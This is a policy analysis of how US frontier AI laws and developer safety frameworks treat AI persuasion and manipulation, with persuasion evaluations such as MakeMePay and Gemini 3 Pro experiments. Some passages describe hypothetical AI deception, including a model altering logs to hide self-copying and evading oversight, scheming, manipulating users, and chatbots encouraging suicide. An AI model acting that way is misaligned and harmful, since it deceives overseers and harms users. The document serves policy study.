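A remark at the Illinois signing suggests that lawmakers had more kinds of harm in mind than they wrote into SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, argued that the harms were not theoretical and mentioned "the first AI-inspired mass shooting". If a chatbot inspired a gunman by encouraging him, the harm came from its influence on him. The bill would cover this only if there were more than 50 victims and if encouraging a killer counted as murder by an unsupervised model. Most mass shootings would not meet the first condition, and the second is doubtful.

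### When the model deceives its developer

Deception also appears in the laws' definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state. The definition covers cases where a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California allows 15 days after discovery to report an incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

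For example, a model might alter its activity log to hide from engineers that it has copied itself to another server. The developer would probably have to report this even if nobody was hurt. If the same model told equally calculated lies about a political candidate to a million customers, the developer would not have to report it. The clause treats deception as a warning sign of losing control over the model, regardless of its effect on customers' beliefs.

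A developer can still assess manipulation and describe the results in its published framework, but it isn't clear that the state could hold the company to that part. All three laws require large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the laws define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that abandoned its manipulation tests could argue that they were never legally part of its framework.

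### State and federal proposals

Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that state legislatures had more than 1,500 AI bills before them in 2026. Some of these may list manipulation, but the prominent frontier bills do not. Illinois's HB 4705, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is one that comes close. It would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", and would set up a system for reporting safety incidents that involve chatbots. Its synopsis doesn't mention manipulation, but a bill like this could bring harm to individual users into a frontier AI law.

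The broadest list in Congress is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. Developers would have to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no casualty or damage threshold. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model deceives the people who oversee it. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

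The election campaign from the first case could plausibly fall under this list as an erosion of civil liberties, or as use by a foreign adversary if a hostile government paid for it. The fraud and the suicides fit the list poorly. The bill can more easily be read to cover manipulation than the state laws can, but only because some of its terms are so vague.

Most other federal proposals adopt the states' approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It covers harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. The fraud might count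 as harmful autonomous action, and the draft separately raises criminal penalties for AI-assisted fraud, but the election campaign and the suicides would not be covered.

The draft would also bar states for three years from legislating on how developers build AI systems, but states could still regulate how people use those systems. A state could still pass a law on companion chatbots, but it probably couldn't add manipulation to the harms that a developer must assess before release.

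Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that it uses the same two figures but drops fraud and extortion, and requires the risk to be imminent and to stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A shorter list makes some sense because the government could use the bill to ask a federal judge to halt a model, which is a stronger power than requiring reports. But the bill would override certain state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

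Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, does not centre on a list of catastrophic harms. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would make developers liable for harm including financial loss, reputational injury and "psychological anguish", and would impose a duty of care on chatbots. Of the federal proposals, this one deals most directly with the suicides, because each family could sue without waiting for 50 others. It offers little against the election campaign, because no voter suffers an injury she could sue over.

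*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters story, describes talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and letting the commerce secretary demand proof and send auditors. Such an open-ended duty could cover manipulation. But Thune spoke of "more consequential threats" and Klobuchar of the greatest risks, which suggests they had the usual catastrophes in mind. In early September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Maria Cantwell's later framework also concerns "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To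 Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Outside Congress, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The Associated Press and Forbes reported commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern company governance and add no duty to look for manipulation. An auditor under the accord could check whether a company follows its own rules on manipulation, if it has any.

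### Severe and countable harms first

Lawmakers mainly justify a short list by arguing that government should start with the worst harms. The findings in SB 53 call for "targeted interventions" and mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

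A good argument for leaving manipulation out is that a narrow list can win votes from both parties. Everyone agrees that 50 deaths are bad, and an official can count them, but people disagree about whether a chatbot distorted an election or merely helped one side make its case. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, which is hard to imagine for a bill that required the state to judge political persuasion.

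The reporting system also works only for harms that happen at a particular time. All three laws require an incident report to give the date of the incident. An explosion, a theft or a model's escape from its server has a date, but if a chatbot gradually makes its users more suspicious of vaccines over two years, there is no date to report and no moment when a 72-hour deadline could start.

This is a good reason not to treat manipulation as a reportable incident, but it doesn't justify exempting developers from assessing it. The laws already separate the two duties, so a legislature could require developers to cover manipulation in their frameworks and leave it out of incident reporting.

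The claim that the listed harms are easier to verify is also weaker than it seems. Deaths are easy to count after a catastrophe, but developers have to judge the risk before release, when loss of control is at least as hard to measure as persuasion. Researchers can ask a thousand volunteers to talk to a model and count how many change their minds, but they cannot ethically let a model escape human control to count the deaths it causes.

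The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives limited support for leaving manipulation out of frontier AI laws. Its survey of risks includes the manipulation of public opinion through disinformation, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom convened the working group that wrote the report after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and the group published it in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and SB 53 tries to put these into law. Those recommendations concern what companies should disclose, and they would also work with a longer list of harms.

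"Severe harms first" also implies that lawmakers may add other harms later, which is doubtful in California. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not catastrophic risk. The annual review therefore covers which companies the law should apply to, but not which harms. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend any change to their states' laws in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad, so the gap in its review may matter outside the state too.

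Lobbying probably doesn't explain why SB 53 leaves out manipulation, because SB 1047, the tougher bill from the year before, hadn't listed it either. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, does report that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 records that TechNet and other trade groups would oppose the bill unless it was amended. An earlier Assembly analysis describes mandatory annual audits from 2030, which the final law lacks.

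### Free speech

American law makes it much harder to regulate persuasion than to regulate help with weapons. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and to force people to speak. It has an exception for fraud but no general exception for false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

Courts have struck down two California laws on misleading election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged a law against "materially deceptive" election content after he made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert that imitated her voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 because it restricted far too much protected speech, including parody, and struck it down in August 2025. A companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content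 was also struck down because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the more important case for risk lists because it concerned a reporting requirement rather than a ban. California had required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on contested political questions. If SB 53 listed manipulation, developers would have to publish and defend how they define it and at what point a model becomes too manipulative. A company could argue that this is the same kind of compulsion.

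*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) extends the argument to AI models. It contends that the First Amendment protects much of what they produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. On this view, a rule discouraging persuasive answers would harm readers who want a strong case for an opinion.

Another worry is that an elected official might enforce the rule. In New York, the elected attorney general can sue developers for violations. If manipulation were on the list, an attorney general could investigate a company for helping the other party persuade voters. Even an honest investigation shortly before an election would look partisan.

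How strong these objections are depends on what the law would require. A state that told developers to keep models from expressing one-sided political opinions would almost certainly lose in court. A duty to publish measurements is easier to defend. A result such as "after ten minutes of conversation, 8% of participants changed their answer" is a fact about a product, and courts give the government more room to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. The *X Corp.* ruling left alone the same law's simpler duty to publish terms of service. It would be hard to define the test without defining which opinions count as distorted, and a developer could still argue that any official test of "manipulation" takes a side.

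Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech and let most of the lawsuit continue.

But even a narrow rule against harmful influence can be struck down. In 2014, in the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a state law that prohibited encouraging or advising suicide. It kept the part that prohibited assisting suicide. A legislature that wanted to cover the chatbot in the third case would have to account for this distinction between encouraging or advising suicide and assisting it.

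The free-speech objection seems decisive against having an American regulator apply the EU code's entry as written, because officials would have to decide where persuasion becomes "distortion". The objection is much weaker against requiring developers to measure and disclose how persuasive their models are. It has no force against covering supervised fraud, which the state laws also leave out.

### Separate laws for separate harms

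The last reason is that other laws already deal with manipulation where it does concrete damage. More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington regulate companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing human relationship. According to Mondaq's overview of state lawmaking, preventing emotional manipulation and protecting mental health are central aims of these companion laws. The laws generally require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have safeguards against self-harm. They can also apply to chatbots that remember earlier conversations, even if those chatbots aren't sold as companions.

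This is a strong argument in the case of the 80 suicides. A companion law applies from the first death, and nobody has to show that the deaths came from a single incident. It also applies to the company that runs the chatbot, which can change the product within days. California's version lets people injured by a violation sue. A catastrophic-risk statute would add little except a duty to look for the problem before release, though that duty might save the first users.

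The argument that separate laws already cover manipulation is weak for the election campaign. Deepfake laws concern fabricated pictures and recordings, and the campaign's four million text conversations contain neither. Some of these laws have also failed in court, as in *Kohls*. People who defend leaving manipulation out can't easily argue both that speech law forbids the state from regulating election deception and that separate laws on election deception make a frontier listing unnecessary.

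California has a law that fits the campaign better. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. The agents that pose as neighbours would probably violate it. But the duty is on whoever runs the bots, and these operators are abroad, use false names, and are paid by people who don't expect to be taken to court in California. The developer may have millions of the conversations on its servers, but none of the three frontier laws requires it to check them.

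## OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from its list

American law leaves developers free to decide whether their own safety frameworks cover manipulation. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is safe to develop and release. It tracked persuasion as a risk category in the framework from December 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category in a second version.

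### Persuasion as a tracked risk

The first version of OpenAI's list tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI intended the list to be the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category covered model output that changes what people believe or do, in articles as well as conversations, whether by fair or unfair means. It also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

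OpenAI worried mainly that AI would make persuasive content cheap to produce. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. For almost no money, a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's rationale | What the rating triggered |
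|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | Nothing |
| Medium | Like typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | A significant aid to biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and typical scams | Nothing; OpenAI could release the model |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium |
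| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development, except for safety, until safeguards brought the risk down to high |

OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards. It used the rating with safeguards to decide whether it could release the model, while a high rating without them was enough to require tighter security against theft. Restricting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. At the critical level, OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that the model wouldn't start such tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

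The gap between OpenAI's medium and high thresholds for persuasion was very large. A model reached medium when it could argue as well as an average stranger, but it reached high only when it could match a country-wide change agent. OpenAI didn't explain who counts as one, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show a model had reached that level. The company did admit that its thresholds were speculative.

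### The tests, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, above low risk. This made GPT-4o a medium-risk model overall, because a model's overall rating was its highest in any category. According to the *GPT-4o system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, researchers compared its articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional writers. The AI content was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the text version just over a threshold OpenAI had set in advance.

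The voice version's risk rating stayed at low. More than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race listened to a recording of the model or a human, or talked with one of them. The model's recordings shifted their hypothetical party preferences 78% as much as the human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI recordings, so the shifts had almost disappeared.

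OpenAI tested later models such as o1 and o3-mini using r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters compared the models' replies with forum members' replies. The models scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of the human replies, below the 95th percentile that OpenAI treated as clearly superhuman. The test measures how persuasive raters find a reply, and they can rate it highly without changing their own minds.

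By February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI was relying on two games between AI models to test persuasion, described in its *GPT-4.5 system card*. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100 and instructions to spend it rationally. Across 1,000 conversations, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment 57% of the time, the highest rate of any model. It often succeeded by asking for only $2 or $3, so it collected less in total than deep research, OpenAI's research agent, which obtained 21% of the money on offer.

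In MakeMeSay, the manipulating model wins if it gets GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", and GPT-4o can't guess the word afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games. Deep research won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o won as the manipulator.

OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for persuasion, but these games are weak evidence of how well a model persuades people. GPT-4o loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money, and a trick that works on it may fail on a person. The games also ranked the same models very differently, which suggests that they don't measure a single ability. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game tests.

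None of the ratings held back a release, since OpenAI could release any model at medium.

### Five criteria, and persuasion measured against each

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework also has research categories for capabilities that don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

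Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI says that the framework covers risks meeting its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It adds that many of the challenges need solutions at a systemic or societal level. OpenAI doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails, so readers have to infer its view on some of them from its other statements.

A risk is plausible if there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm. Persuasion seems to meet this criterion, and in 2023 OpenAI itself described a path from extreme persuasiveness to the control of nation-states. The best argument against its plausibility is that the path is long, since propaganda kills only if people believe it and act violently on it, and if nobody stops them. But OpenAI accepts a long path for AI self-improvement, which it tracks because faster research could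 bring new dangers before its oversight catches up. A campaign that talks people out of a vaccine during an epidemic seems to have at least as direct a path to severe harm.

OpenAI's argument about measurability is much stronger. The criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a test based on persuading GPT-4o to hand over $3 doesn't do that. But OpenAI had already measured persuasion directly on volunteers when it tested GPT-4o. It also made nuclear weapons risks a research category, even though it concedes that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to move persuasion to the research categories, but it doesn't explain leaving persuasion out of them.

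OpenAI's explanation points most directly to the severity criterion. An ordinary influence operation doesn't kill thousands of people. The hypothetical $1.2 billion pension fraud in the discussion of the state laws exceeds their threshold, but it is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage. If a model helped a faction win an election by deceit and nobody died, the harm would barely count. Persuasion fails this criterion partly because the definition leaves out the damage to democracy that was central to the 2023 category. OpenAI can answer that it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

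An outcome is net new if it was out of reach with the tools of 2021, or out of reach at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. Persuasion seems to meet this criterion easily. Propaganda, advertising and paid trolls all existed in 2021, so AI arguably adds nothing new in kind, but a small group could not have held a million individual conversations with voters. Cost also changed, and OpenAI's original reason for tracking persuasion was that models make it so cheap.

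The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or that nobody can feasibly undo it. OpenAI can argue that it bans the accounts behind a campaign, that the press exposes the campaign and that people change their minds back. The effects of the GPT-4o experiment were tiny a week later, which supports this argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks this criterion is the only technical explanation for the exclusion, and he accepts that the framework needn't cover a harm if society can cope with it after it starts. But he objects that the people who would have to undo the damage from persuasion may be persuaded not to. A model at the old critical level could presumably convince its users that it was below that level.

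Mowshowitz's argument is strong for the critical level but weak for a model that persuades about as well as an op-ed. Election manipulation falls somewhere in between, since the result usually stands even if voters later learn that someone deceived them.

OpenAI was right that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria at the medium level, because it fails on severity and probably on irremediability. At the high and critical levels, it most clearly fails on measurability, and OpenAI created the research categories partly for capabilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously. The higher levels seem the right ones to judge persuasion by, since the framework is about preparing for future models.

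Parts of the old category survive in the research categories. Long-range autonomy includes the ability to carry out social engineering attacks when a larger operation needs them, and undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could trick people during a cyberattack or deceive its overseers. As in the state laws' rules on incident reports, the main omission is deception of the general public.

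### What replaced the category

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, moves persuasion to three other places. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Its investigators look for misuse and shut down influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The framework itself mentions further work, including studies of users' emotional well-being and support for state laws on labelling where AI content comes from.

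These measures cover different cases from a rule against manipulation. The ban on campaigning covers a political party's openly labelled chatbot, which may do little harm. If a model developed a habit of manipulating users on its own, it would break the Model Spec, but no customer would have broken a rule and investigators would have no covert campaign to find.

The Model Spec and the usage policies also work at a different time from the old framework, which required OpenAI to test, before release, how persuasive a model was with its safeguards off. They are themselves safeguards, and without that test it is harder to tell how much depends on them. If foreign agents pose as voters' neighbours before an election, OpenAI may well find and close the accounts, but only after some of the conversations have taken place.

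There is still a good reason to monitor models after release. If the danger lies in distribution and repeated exposure, as OpenAI wrote about GPT-4.5, records of real use can reveal dangers that laboratory tests mostly miss. This supports adding monitoring, but it would justify dropping the tests only if they were useless or very expensive, and OpenAI hasn't claimed either.

### Critics and defenders

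Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered reactions to the decision for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that it ignores context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing rules on use.

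Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models "seem to be inching up" on it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium risk on persuasion, which fits her description.

Mowshowitz would keep persuasion on the list because he thinks a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. He agrees that OpenAI and society can handle medium-level problems outside the framework. But he doubts that any societal response could cope with a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

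A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune anonymously that he thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than weapons or hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary otherwise quite critical of the new version, calls the removal of persuasion "right". It expresses some worry about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

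That distinction seems the most useful contribution to the debate. The 2023 category put convincing op-eds and con tricks on the same scale, so a model could get a worse rating by becoming better at honest argument. OpenAI could have narrowed the category to trickery, which MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, though flawed, already tested.

Etzioni's suspicion about revenue is harder to support. OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list, though that category cost it a good deal in 2026. If the company tended to drop categories as its models approached the risk thresholds, cybersecurity would have been the obvious candidate. Bogen's concern holds up better, because OpenAI stopped publishing persuasion ratings when it dropped the category, so outsiders can no longer tell whether newer models have moved beyond medium.

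### The current framework

OpenAI announced another revision on 18 August 2026. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the research on Astra remained paused until it could meet tougher security standards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together in the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment, but didn't mention persuasion.

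OpenAI still referred to its April 2025 framework when it rated Astra critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release.

OpenAI has committed to publishing evaluations for each tracked category. Persuasion is no longer one, so its system cards no longer have to cover it. When OpenAI announced the change, GPT-4.5 was the most recent model on its list of published findings. Newer cards can still discuss persuasion, but without the old scale to compare results against.

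### Anthropic, Meta and the EU duty

Persuasion was an unusual item on a company's risk list even while OpenAI included it. Mowshowitz wrote in April 2025 that other companies' comparable frameworks did not include it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, so the comparison is firm only for 2025.

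As signatories of the EU code, OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess harmful manipulation even if their own policies don't list it. OpenAI addresses this requirement in a separate document from May 2026, which also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how the company meets its legal duties, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI therefore includes harmful manipulation in the document for regulators but not in the Preparedness Framework, on which that document is based.

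OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The code's entry also includes the distortion of beliefs and the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, which OpenAI's definition doesn't mention. An assistant that gradually steers one minister is covered by the code but not clearly by OpenAI's definition.

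The document sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has only one paragraph on harmful manipulation. In that paragraph, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but not yet for manipulation.

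This appears to fall short of the code, which requires tiers for manipulation. But the published document is a summary, and the full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain them. If it doesn't, the newness of the field is a weak excuse, because OpenAI wrote loss-of-control tiers even though it describes most of them as exploratory.

Anthropic has the same duty. Since the code doesn't require it to publish its full framework or model reports, it could meet the duty without telling the public where it draws the line on manipulation.

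## Google DeepMind's provisional manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk list, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The framework sets critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind has also published experiments on manipulation and its conclusion about one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders can trace most of the steps from the threshold to a release decision.

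### What the level requires

Google DeepMind calls the threshold "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially" or "severe". Its framework also doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, though the company's experiments concern public policy, finance and health.

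Google DeepMind's level refers to "beliefs and behavior", while the EU code's entry covers the distortion of behaviour *or* beliefs. Distorted beliefs that nobody acts on can therefore fit the EU entry but fall short of Google DeepMind's level.

"Additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. This makes the level stricter than a comparison with rival chatbots would, since a model that is no more persuasive than its competitors can still reach it.

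Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory", meaning that it may change substantially. The company calls research that treats manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares developers' safety policies, also distinguishes this threshold from the company's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

### What falls outside it

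The level covers only misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as threat actors using a deployed or stolen model to cause harm. It would clearly cover foreign agents who have a model pose as voters' neighbours, but not an assistant that flatters a user into a delusion, because nobody is misusing the assistant. The framework has a separate threshold for models that might undermine human control, but it concerns evading oversight, not influencing the public.

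The phrase about interactions narrows the level further. If a propagandist uses a model to write 50,000 fake news articles, the readers never interact with the model, so the campaign seems to fall outside the level however many people believe the articles. The EU entry has no such limit. Google signed the EU code, so it has to consider this case somewhere, perhaps in the full framework it gives the AI Office.

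### Security, and what happens below the level

For a model that reaches this threshold, the company recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect against theft. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its safeguards. Level 2+ builds on the second level of a scale from RAND, a research institute, and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Version 3.1 introduced it for manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks. The company recommends levels 3 and 4 for the AI research thresholds.

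Google DeepMind does not set a higher security level for manipulation because it expects the harm to unfold more slowly than in other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be immediate or irremediable follows similar reasoning, but OpenAI dropped the risk, while Google DeepMind kept it with weaker security.

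The argument is reasonable for a campaign run on Google's own service, where staff can spot it and close the accounts. It is weaker if someone steals the model, which is what security is meant to prevent. The thief runs the model on their own computers, where no developer sees the conversations, and social defences work only if someone discovers the campaign.

A model that reaches the level must have safeguards and a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before any general release. Although the definition of the level leaves out any comparison with competitors, that body may take into account what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

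Google DeepMind deems the risk from a model below the level acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. In version 3.1, the company introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. It set these for weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

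In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the fullest account of how Google DeepMind measures manipulation. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The control group read flip cards that favoured one option. The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one option. For the "explicit steering" group, the researchers also instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the "non-explicit steering" group, they named no tactics and instructed it not to invent misinformation or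 deceive the participant.

Afterwards the participants gave their view again and received offers that tested whether they would act on it.

- In the policy experiments, they discussed questions such as live facial recognition or a national minimum wage in India. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen strategy.
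- In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Participants in the policy experiments couldn't leave the browser window, which stopped them from finding this out earlier but also from checking the model's claims, as a sceptical voter might at home.

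The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A participant who began on the other side "flipped" by crossing the midpoint of the scale, even if only from 49 to 51. A participant who began neutral or on the model's side "strengthened" a belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, as in a move from 60 to 80 or from 90 to 95. Neither measure records how far people moved on average.

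The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. For example, 174 of the 553 card readers who began on the other side of a policy question flipped (31%), compared with 232 of 508 people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model (46%). The odds are 174 to 379 and 232 to 276, and dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. An asterisk in the table marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

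| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Flipped belief | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Strengthened belief | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
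| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

### Differences between subjects and countries

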